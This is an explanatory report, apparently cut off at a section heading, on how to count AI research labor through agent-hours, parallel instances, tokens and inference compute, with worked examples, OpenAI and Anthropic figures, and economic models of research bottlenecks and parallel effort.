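# Counting AI research labor in agent-hours, parallel instances, tokens and inference compute

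## What is being counted, and why

The companies that build the most capable AI models now use them to do research work. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic type instructions in ordinary English, and software then writes the code for an experiment, starts it and reports the outcome. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It reports that the leading companies use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to build better ones.

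Four counts describe how much AI research labor a company uses: the hours that AI agents run, the number of agents running at once, the amount of text they process, and the computing power used to run them. All four measure what goes into research, not how much faster the research goes as a result, which is harder to measure.

### One task, from request to result

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), with little or no human input between steps. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent runs in a loop. The model reads the request and writes text that includes a command. A separate program runs the command and adds the computer's response to the record of the exchange. The model then reads the longer record and writes the next command, and so on until it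 writes a final answer or someone stops it.

In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a small test model would learn better with a different learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model changes at each point in its training. The researcher describes the idea in a paragraph and asks an agent to try it. The agent finds the relevant part of the team's code, writes the new schedule, and starts a *subagent* (an agent started by another agent rather than by a person) to write tests for it. Once the tests pass, the main agent launches two training runs, one with the old schedule and one with the new, and checks their logs every few minutes. One run runs out of memory and crashes. The agent changes a setting in both runs, so that the comparison stays fair, and restarts them. Three hours after the request, it compares the results, draws a chart and writes half a page reporting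 that the new schedule did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. The researcher reads this and decides whether the idea deserves a larger run.

Real use looks much like the invented case, in which the person made the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, sorts the work that agents do for the company's researchers into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

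Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish research engineers, who write code, watch experiments and fix bugs, from research scientists, who choose hypotheses and interpret surprising results. At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for engineering. One participant from a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built alone.

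### From chips to finished work

A company's chips run a model, which reads and writes text in units called *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. An agent's running time consists of the time the model spends processing tokens and the time spent waiting for commands to finish. In that time, the agent sometimes produces finished work, such as the half-page report.

*Inference* means running a trained model, as opposed to training one. An *instance* is one running copy of a model or agent, and a company can run as many instances of the same model as its chips allow.

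The learning-rate test shows where each count comes from. The main agent runs for three hours and the subagent for half an hour, which makes 3.5 agent-hours. At most two agents run at once. Suppose they take 100 steps in total, write 50,000 tokens, and read 50,000 new ones, such as code files and error messages. The model rereads the record at every step, and the record averages perhaps 50,000 tokens, so total reading comes to about 5 million tokens. Nearly all of that is cached input, which the model has already processed and can reread with much less computation.

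Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations for each token it generated. It also estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, doing about 10²⁵ operations a day. That is roughly 240 trillion operations a second per chip. At those rates, one H100 would take about 40 seconds to four minutes to generate the 100,000 new tokens in the example. Rereading would increase this time, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

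| Count | Where in the chain | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Chips running a model | A few minutes of one H100 |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | 50,000 written, about 5 million read |
| Agent-hours | Time that agents run | 3.5 |
| Concurrency | Agents running at the same moment | Peak of 2, average of about 1.2 |

The agent ran for three hours but used only a few minutes of chip time, because it spent most of those hours waiting for the two training runs. The runs used chips of their own. If each occupied eight chips for an hour, they took 16 chip-hours in total, far more than the agent did. Inference compute doesn't include those chip-hours. Economists call the computing that experiments use *experimental compute*, and much of the argument over whether agent counts matter depends on it.

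None of the four counts measures whether the work produced a useful result. If the agent had spent its three hours on the wrong file, every number in the table could have been the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 percent of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. The rest fail or need a person to step in, but the time agents spend on them still counts toward agent-hours.

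The figure people most want from these counts is the *human-researcher equivalent*, the number of human researchers who would do the same work in the same time. If a person would have needed six hours for the learning-rate test, the agents did the work of two researchers during the three hours they ran. Logs don't record this number, so it has to be calculated from one of the four counts and an assumption about what a person would have done. The assumption usually affects the result more than the count does.

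The word "equivalent" is also too strong for current models. In a November 2026 test by Kelly Hong, which appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted real tasks from the organization's work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. None of the six met the standard the organization sets for its employees.

### Inputs and results

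A farmer can run a tractor for twice as many hours this year and bring in the same harvest, because the field needed rain rather than more ploughing. Tractor hours measure input, not results such as tonnes of wheat. They are still worth knowing because they affect fuel use, wear and wages.

Agent-hours, concurrency, tokens and inference compute all measure inputs to research. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) also classes agent use as an input, and it lists lines of code changed, experiments run and an index of model capability as outputs. Of these outputs, only the capability index describes the model itself. Code and experiments are products of an agent's work, but they are also inputs to building a better model.

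In its September post, OpenAI also cautioned that data on how much code its teams write is easy to gather but hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI noted that its available computing had also grown a great deal since 2025. The increase in experiments may be due to agents or to the added computing.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives two reasons why it is hard to measure research progress directly instead of counting inputs. Gains in capability become visible only in a finished model, so the measure always lags. Estimating how much of a gain came from AI labor also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and from larger training runs. The main advantage of input counts is that they are available while the research is still going on.

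### Why anyone counts

A company has to find, hire and train additional human researchers, while running more copies of a model takes more chips. Epoch AI points out that, across a whole economy, the human population cannot double in a year but the stock of AI chips can, and that OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Copies can also work around the clock.

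Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the idea as an equation. They imagine an AI that can fully replace a human AI researcher, and give the total research labor of a company as

$$L = H + \frac{A K}{c}$$

Here $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K$ is the computing available for inference, $c$ is the computing that one copy needs, and $A$ is how much useful work the company's algorithms get from each unit of computing. The fraction is the number of copies.

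Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model, so $L$ is 11,000. If the copies find a way to run the same model with half the computing, $A$ doubles, the same chips run 20,000 copies, and $L$ becomes 21,000. Those 20,000 copies can then look for the next saving. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly further savings get harder to find and on what else research needs. Because of this loop, people who worry about a sudden acceleration want to know how large the AI workforce is and how fast it is growing. Present agents cannot fully replace a researcher, so for now the equation describes a possible future, and putting today's token counts into it overstates $L$.

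A more immediate reason to count is that agents produce code, experiments and decisions that someone ought to check, and the number of people who can check them grows slowly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*. A larger AI workforce can widen the gap by producing more work to review each day, and companies may also employ fewer researchers to review it.

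Agents can also be easier to oversee than people, because they leave detailed logs that can be audited and AI tools can do part of the review. A count of agents doesn't show whether they make oversight easier or harder overall, but without one it is hard to say how much work there is to check. The ratio of agent labor to human labor is therefore worth tracking. By OpenAI's count, it passed one to one around June 2026.

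Toner and colleagues also worry that faster research would give researchers, executives and governments less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Much of the acceleration could happen inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside.

### The case that labor is not the limit

Many people who follow AI research closely think the size of the agent workforce matters much less than a count of agents suggests. Their main argument is that an idea about training a model is worth little until someone tests it, and a convincing test may need thousands of chips. If a company can afford ten such tests a month and already has a hundred good ideas waiting, another ten thousand agents will mostly add to the backlog. Critics of this view reply that better researchers choose better experiments and can learn from a small run what others learn from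 a large one. The disagreement is about how far labor can substitute for experimental compute.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computing and research labor substitute for each other at four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, so they could estimate this *elasticity of substitution* from how each company changed its mix of the two. An elasticity above one means labor can largely make up for scarce computing, while one near zero means that adding either is almost useless without more of the other.

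Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which favors the people who expect an acceleration. When they replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and changed nothing else, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and favors the skeptics. Both results rest on 27 observations and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates, and with so little data I would not rely on either.

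A second argument is that the tasks agents cannot do limit how much they can speed up research. Suppose agents instantly do 80 percent of the work of a research project. The remaining 20 percent still takes people as long as before, so the project goes only five times faster, however many agents the company adds. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

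Which tasks agents can do may matter more than how many agents there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two in a formal model. Better technology can give a company more AI research input per unit of compute, or it can shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. A count of agents or tokens will reflect the extra input but may not change when the human-only share shrinks, even if that share was holding the research back.

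Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat human labor, experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs, any of which can become the bottleneck. They also roughly estimate whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. By their calculation, this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index to make research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The 9 percent comes from engineers' reported gains, which are weak evidence, but the estimate suggests that AI research can involve a very large number of agents without yet having a self-sustaining feedback loop.

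The skeptics' case weakens one reason for counting much more than the other, because code that no person has read is a problem whether or not it speeds up progress. A long period in which agents multiply but research barely accelerates would also be less reassuring than it looks. Chan and colleagues point out that a single activity that still depends on people, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back an otherwise almost fully automated process. If AI then learned to do it, progress could speed up abruptly, because the rest of the workforce would already be in place.

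## Agent-hours and how long agents run

The most direct way to measure the size of an AI workforce is to add up how long its agents run. An *agent-hour* is one agent running for one hour of clock time. An *agent-workday* is eight agent-hours, to match a standard human working day. An agent that runs continuously completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours.

### From log to total

Agent software keeps a log as it runs. Each time the agent sends text to the model, receives a reply or runs a command, the software adds a line with the time and the session it belongs to. The first and last lines of a session give its start and stop times. To get a company's total, an analyst takes the difference for every session, adds the differences together and divides by eight:

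$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \left(e_i - s_i - w_i\right)$$

Here $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the start and end times of session $i$ in hours, $w_i$ is any waiting time the analyst excludes, and $W$ is the total in agent-workdays. Overlapping sessions each count in full, so one person can log more than 24 agent-hours in a day.

The arithmetic leaves two decisions to the analyst: which sessions belong in the sum, and what counts as waiting.

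### One researcher's day

Suppose a researcher uses three agents in a day. Agent A runs from 9:00 to 15:00 and spends two of those hours waiting for a training job. Agent B runs from 10:00 to 14:00. At 11:00 it splits its task among four subagents and sits idle until they finish at 13:00. Agent C starts at 17:00, as the researcher leaves, and runs until 03:00, with a six-hour wait for another training job in the middle.

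| | Clock time | Hours running | Hours waiting | Hours active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9:00–15:00 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent B | 10:00–14:00 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B's four subagents | 11:00–13:00 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Agent C | 17:00–03:00 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | 28 | 10 | 18 |

An analyst could report any of four totals for this day, and the largest is 2.8 times the smallest.

| What the analyst counts | Agent-hours | Agent-workdays |
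|---|---|---|
| All running time | 28 | 3.5 |
| All running time, without subagents | 20 | 2.5 |
| Active time only | 18 | 2.25 |
| Active time only, without subagents | 10 | 1.25 |

There is a strong case for counting subagents, because otherwise agents would appear to work less as they delegated more. If agent B had done its four subagents' work itself, one piece after another, it would have been active for ten hours. With subagents, B was active for two hours and the subagents for a combined eight, which also makes ten. In practice, splitting a task adds some time, because each subagent has to read its instructions and often the same files. Leaving the subagents out would cut the total from ten hours to two for the same work.

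Whether to count the time an agent spends waiting for a training job is harder to decide. A waiting agent does no work and uses almost no compute, which is a good reason to leave that time out of a measure of labor. But the human workday used for comparison also includes waiting, and nobody subtracts it. A waiting agent also has access to the company's systems and will act on them as soon as the job ends, so a security team has reason to count all the running time. For measuring labor, active time with subagents seems the best of the four totals.

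Time spent waiting for a person can make up most of an agent-hour count. Suppose a fourth agent stops at 17:30 to ask whether it may delete some old files, and nobody answers until 9:00 the next morning. If the analyst uses only session start and end times, this agent adds 15.5 hours, almost two agent-workdays, during which it did nothing. Few people would want to count those hours, but they can be hard to exclude because a log may show a long gap without showing the reason for it.

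### The 30-minute rule

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a study by OpenAI's economists of the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. It measures running time within each *turn*, which is one request from a user and the work that follows it. The measure adds up the time the system took to answer each request and includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. It leaves out longer gaps, because an agent silent for that long is often paused or waiting for its user. All of a turn's time counts toward the day the turn began, so agent C's three hours after midnight would count toward the day before.

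A limit on gap length cannot distinguish one kind of waiting from another. Suppose agent C starts its training job with a command that returns only when the job is done. The log shows a six-hour gap, and the rule removes it. If agent C instead checks the job every 20 minutes, no gap reaches the limit and all six hours count, though C does the same work. Depending on how A, B and C wait, the rule gives the invented day any total from 18 to 28 hours, assuming subagents count. Johnston and colleagues do not mention subagents when they describe the rule.

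They also exclude non-interactive turns, such as those a script starts in a batch. A researcher whose script launches 200 agents, each reading one transcript of a model's behavior, would add nothing to the total. The rule can therefore undercount heavy research use while it overcounts agents that check on slow jobs.

By this measure, the median OpenAI employee using Codex on June 11, 2026 ran it for 2.5 hours, or about a third of an agent-workday. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock and up nearly 88 percent since April 7. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives a figure of more than 60 hours for the top group. Outside OpenAI, daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25 percent among users with business accounts and about 50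 percent among individuals, from much lower levels.

When the spread is this wide, few people are close to the average. If nine people each run agents for 2.5 hours and a tenth runs them for 71, the average is 9.4 hours, or about 1.2 agent-workdays per person. The average is useful for estimating the size of the whole workforce but is a poor guide to how a typical researcher works.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

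The best-known figure of this kind is an average for OpenAI's research organization. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that by mid-August the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, which is equivalent to roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

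In the post, OpenAI counts every member of the research organization as a "researcher", including some people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The ratio's denominator therefore includes their labor. Suppose the organization had 100 people, and 60 of them did research in the narrower sense and ran nearly all the agents. Its 310 agent-workdays a day would be 3.1 per member but about 5.2 per person doing research.

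OpenAI also states that its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly. The true total was therefore probably somewhat higher. Incomplete coverage makes trends harder to read, since adding a tool to the count makes existing agent-hours look like growth.

The post doesn't explain how OpenAI treats waiting time, which is probably its most important omission. In the invented day, waiting made up 10 of the 28 hours. If the proportion at OpenAI were the same and the 3.1 included all the waiting time, the ratio for active time would be about 2.0. The real proportion could be quite different. Monitoring training runs was among the uses that grew most at OpenAI in 2026, and an agent that monitors a run spends most of its time waiting.

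OpenAI also does not say directly whether the 3.1 figure includes subagents. The phrase "total agent runtime" suggests that it does, and eWeek reports the same, citing another outlet. But OpenAI's sentence about subagents follows its discussion of how many agents researchers run at once, and refers to daily peaks.

Finally, the ratio assumes a standard eight-hour workday for people instead of using the hours they actually worked. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) repeated the 3.1 figure for OpenAI two days later, with a note giving the same eight-hour basis. If OpenAI's researchers work ten hours a day, their agents run about 2.5 hours for each hour a person works.

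### Later figures and other companies

OpenAI's number has since nearly doubled. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers the company's November post, agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October. That is 45.6 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. The article reports an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday, consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that the ratio was below one before June.

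If agents' running time matched people's working hours in early June, it tripled in the next two and a half months, then grew by a further 84 percent in the two months or so after that. Growth had slowed but was still very fast. The comparison assumes that OpenAI calculated both figures the same way, but the September figure is per workday of human labor and the October figure is per researcher, which may not be quite the same.

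OpenAI appears to be the only leading developer that has published an agent-hour total. Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude led. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

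OpenAI's research organization had 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one in mid-August, so agents supplied about 76 percent of its total hours. Claude led 26 percent of the work at Anthropic that month. These figures do not show that OpenAI had automated three times as much, because they measure different things. Anthropic weights each task by the time it takes a person, so an agent's six-hour wait for a training job does not increase the task's weight. However, Anthropic's index depends partly on ratings that Claude generates, while agent-hours are measured by a clock and require no such judgment.

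Researchers can also time the people instead of the agents. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher divided each staff member's day into ten-minute windows and counted each window once if the person typed at least one message to an agent, however many sessions they were using. If the invented researcher typed messages in 18 windows, the human time would be three hours, against 28 agent-hours. Agent C's ten hours overnight would add only the few minutes spent giving it instructions.

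The METR researcher estimated how long the same tasks would have taken without AI and divided that by this human time. The resulting time-savings factor is much closer to what people want to know than a ratio of running times. But the estimate is a judgment about something that never happened. The human time is also imperfect, because an hour spent reading an agent's report without typing isn't counted.

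### Why 3.1 is not research output

Two days after OpenAI's September post, Kahn (2026) opened a *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, by writing that the company's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day of human work. The article later quotes OpenAI's actual wording, "agent-workdays of effort".

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, which is an input to research. Outputs would be results such as experiments that gave a usable answer or changes that improved a model. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, gives the example of a researcher whose four agents run for about 25 hours in total during one working day. The running time would be the same whether the agents produced five useful implementations of experiments or three useful ones and two dead ends. A less capable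 agent can also run for more hours than a better one because it needs more attempts to finish the same task, so agent-hours could rise as the quality of the work fell.

*Fortune*'s sentence also treats an agent's day as equal to a person's day. This second mistake could make the figure too low as well as too high, because an agent may spend a whole night on something a person would have fixed in ten minutes, or write in ten minutes what would have taken a person all day. The true figure might be 0.3 or 10, and running time alone isn't enough to tell which, so marking the 3.1 down a little wouldn't reliably correct it.

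OpenAI's wording makes the misreading easy. "Effort" suggests something close to work done, and "workday" suggests a person at a desk. "Agent running time, in units of eight hours" would be clumsier but much harder to misunderstand.

### Faster models log fewer hours

Unlike a person's working hours, an agent's hours depend on how quickly the company's chips run the model. Johnston and colleagues add up response times, so doubling a model's response speed halves the hours they count for the same work, apart from any time the model spends waiting for something else.

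Suppose the model in the invented day runs twice as fast, and that it spent all 18 of the original active hours reading and writing. Agent A is active for two hours instead of four and still waits two hours for its training job, so it runs for four hours instead of six. B and its subagents take half as long, because B was waiting only for them. C runs for eight hours instead of ten. Total running time falls from 28 hours to 18. Active time falls from 18 hours to 9, or from 2.25 agent-workdays to about 1.1, even though the researcher gets the same results sooner.

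A change on this scale is plausible. Friar reports that in tests on three publicly available models, Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for running models, returned finished responses 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than the commercial systems tested. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026. If its research agents sped up by the same amount, the 18 active hours in the example would shrink to between 5 and 11. Researchers would probably use the saved time to start more agents, so the company's total agent-hours could still rise, and each agent-hour would contain more work than it did in August.

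Other changes increase the total. A model that reasons for longer before each step logs more hours, whether or not the extra reasoning is worth the time. A company can also save money by having each chip handle more requests at once, which produces more text per chip but makes each request take longer. That company will log more agent-hours than one that pays for speed, even if their agents do identical work. To correct for this, an outsider would need to know how fast each company runs its models for its own researchers.

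## Parallel instances and how many agents run at once

A total of agent-hours doesn't show concurrency, the number of instances running at the same moment. Twenty-four agent-hours could come from one agent running for a day or from 24 agents running for an hour. The second pattern needs far more chips at once and leaves a person with 24 results to check when the hour ends.

### Peak and average

*Peak concurrency* is the largest number of instances running at any moment in a period. *Average concurrency* is the mean over the whole period. If $N(t)$ is the number of agents running at time $t$ and the period lasts $T$ hours, then

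$$\bar N = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T N(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (e_i - s_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the start and end times of agent $i$. The two sides are equal because an agent adds one to $N(t)$ at every instant it runs, so over the whole period it adds exactly its running time. Average concurrency is therefore agent-hours divided by clock hours.

Here is the invented researcher's day from the previous section, hour by hour.

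| Clock time | Agents running | Number | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 10:00–11:00 | A, B | 2 | 2 |
| 11:00–13:00 | A, B and B's four subagents | 6 | 12 |
| 13:00–14:00 | A, B | 2 | 2 |
| 14:00–15:00 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 15:00–17:00 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 17:00–03:00 | C | 1 | 10 |
| 03:00–09:00 | None | 0 | 0 |

The peak is 6 with subagents and 2 without. The average depends on the period chosen. It is 28 ÷ 24, or about 1.2, over 24 hours, about 1.6 from the first agent's start to the last agent's finish, and 2.25 from 9:00 to 17:00. The peak can also mislead because it includes agent B, which sat idle from 11:00 to 13:00 while its subagents worked.

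Unlike peaks, averages can be added across people. If ten researchers each have a day like this one, their combined average is about 11.7 whenever they work, but their combined peak is 60 if their busy hours coincide and less than half that if those hours are spread around the clock. The average better indicates the size of an AI workforce. The peak matters more for buying chips and for oversight, which is one of three things that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track.

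An analyst can estimate the average number of agents a company runs at once by multiplying the number it starts per hour by the average number of hours each one runs. This relationship, from the study of queues, is called Little's law. A company that starts 2,000 agents an hour, each running for 15 minutes, has 500 running on average.

### How many agents people run

In its September post, OpenAI tracked how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once and said the number was increasing. The measure uses each researcher's daily peak and includes subagents, so a researcher who starts one agent that briefly starts three subagents reaches four without managing anything in parallel. The number could rise because researchers work on more projects at once or because newer agents start more subagents on their own.

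Johnston and colleagues defined parallel use differently in their study of Codex users. They counted turns in different threads (separate conversations, each with its own workspace) that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, then took each user's highest count in the week before June 11, 2026. More than 10 percent of all users reached three or more. Outside OpenAI, 67.4 percent of users with business accounts and 63.9 percent of individual users ran one turn at a time all week. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7 percent did, and 28.6 percent reached five or more.

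A weekly peak gives a higher share than a daily peak for the same behavior. If every employee ran five agents at once on one working day in five, the weekly measure would be 100 percent and the daily measure would average 20 percent. The difference between OpenAI's daily figures and the Codex figures is therefore not a measure of growth.

Both measures also make parallel work look more constant than it is. The median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours of Codex on June 11, an average concurrency of about 0.1 over the day. Yet almost nine in ten OpenAI users had overlapping turns at some point that week. Most of them ran several agents for short stretches and none the rest of the time.

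Anthropic has also published a ratio of agent time to human time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August. For someone who works eight hours a day, that is an average of two agents running around the clock, compared with about one in OpenAI's research organization that month. The two companies counted different staff and different kinds of session, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic's researchers run twice as many agents.

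### 950 agents for 21 hours

A single project can involve far more agents than one person's daily work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system. This was biology, not AI research, but it is a useful case because Anthropic reported both the number of agents and the duration. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave only high-level direction.

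Multiplying the two numbers gives 19,950 agent-hours, or about 2,500 eight-hour workdays. That is about ten years of work for a person working 250 days a year.

That product is an upper limit, reached only if all 950 agents started together and ran without a break to the end. If 950 is the number of agents started over the whole search, many could have finished within minutes. At an average of half an hour each, they would have run for 475 agent-hours in total, with about 23 running at a time. If 950 is the peak number running at once, the average was probably lower. The total could exceed 19,950 agent-hours only if the count of 950 excludes subagents.

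The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and cut the list to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Hundreds of agents can easily share the work of finding candidates, because each can examine a stretch of DNA without knowing what the others have found. Choosing the best 20 is harder to divide because it means comparing candidates with one another. The finding began with one agent, which noticed repeats in the DNA by eye, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). The other agents' time was not wasted, since nobody could have known in advance which one would find something.

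People may have contributed more than the count of agents suggests. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, their hours should be counted as input too, and a few hours of good direction could have mattered more than thousands of agent-hours.

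### Repeated work and crowded work

Doubling the number of agents on a project usually less than doubles the useful work, partly because agents working from the same information tend to do the same thing.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a chip can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux operating system, which was one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved about as much as one. Carlini made running agents in parallel useful again by compiling most of the Linux files with an existing compiler and the rest with the new one, which let each agent look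 for bugs in different files.

Coordination can prevent repeated work, but it can also slow agents down. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, described how agents first claimed tasks through a shared file that only one of them could change at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most of them were waiting for the file. Cursor did better when some agents planned and assigned tasks and others carried them out, and it could then put hundreds of agents on one project. Both accounts come from early 2026, and newer models may organize themselves better, but dividing a task that has no natural parts would still be a problem.

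People can also be the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to summarize agents' activity and by monitoring groups of agents instead of individual ones. An agent whose work is waiting for a reader still counts toward concurrency, but it doesn't make the project finish sooner.

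### Steps that have to follow one another

Some steps cannot start until others finish. In the learning-rate test from the beginning of this report, the agent could not compare the two training runs until both had ended, and a hundred agents could not have compared them any earlier.

Amdahl's law applies here just as it does to tasks that only people can do. If a fraction $s$ of a job must be done in sequence and $n$ agents can divide the rest evenly, the job finishes sooner by a factor of

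$$S(n) = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{n}}$$

If a job would take one agent 100 hours and a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 agents would still need 10 hours for the sequential part. They would finish the other 90 hours of work in 0.9 hours, so the whole job would take 10.9 hours, about 9 times as fast as one agent. Ten agents would be about 5 times as fast and a thousand about 9.9 times, but no number of agents could be 10 times as fast.

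The same job shows how concurrency can inflate agent-hours. If all 100 agents stay running for the full 10.9 hours, the logs record 1,090 agent-hours for 100 hours of work, because 99 of the agents spend most of that time waiting for the other one.

Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed, but a company with more agents may attempt a bigger job. Suppose one agent would take 100 hours to do the original job. If the sequential part stays at 10 hours, 100 agents can do 9,010 hours of work in the same time, about 90 times as much. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law, and it fits a database search better because there is always more DNA to read. But the extra work is rarely as valuable as the first part, because a sensible team looks in the most promising places first. Doing 90 times as much work would probably not lead to 90 times as many discoveries.

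### The exponent on parallel labor

Economists face the same problem when they model research by people, and they usually deal with it by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones wrote the growth of knowledge as

$$\dot A = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

In this equation, $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot A$ is the rate at which it grows, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas if $\lambda$ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

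Estimates of $\lambda$ vary widely. Samuel Kortum's *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (1993) put the exponent for patents between 0.1 and 0.6. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which models how fast AI could automate the economy, used 0.7. The choice matters a lot for a large team. Even if the 950 agents in the DNA search had all run from start to finish, they would have counted as about 2 agents at an exponent of 0.1, 61 at 0.6 and 121 at 0.7.

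One reason for the disagreement is that historical data do not reveal $\lambda$ by itself. When knowledge grows at a steady rate $g$ and the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, Jones's equation implies

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and knowledge by 2 percent, then $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is one half. This is equally consistent with two cases. In one, there is no duplication ($\lambda = 1$) but ideas quickly get harder to find ($\phi = -1$). In the other, there is a lot of duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$) but ideas don't get harder to find ($\phi = 0$). Steady growth looks the same in both cases, but they would respond very differently if a company suddenly multiplied its researchers by a hundred.

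It is also unclear whether an exponent estimated from people applies to agents. A field that expands quickly has to hire less able or less experienced people, which lowers the measured exponent, while the thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first. Copies can also share everything they have learned by passing on a file. But they lack the varied educations and hunches of a large group of people, and they tend to have the same idea at the same time, as Carlini's agents did. The speed of growth matters too, because human research had decades to open new fields and organize new laboratories, while a company can multiply its agents within months.

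I find the arguments for a lower exponent somewhat stronger for present agents, at least when a company adds them quickly to existing projects. But a constant exponent probably won't hold over a wide range of agent counts. In the Amdahl's law example, going from 10 agents to 100 raises the speed by a factor of 1.7, an exponent of about 0.24. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 8 percent, an exponent of about 0.03. Extrapolating from the first step to 100,000 agents would therefore greatly overestimate the speed.

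### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

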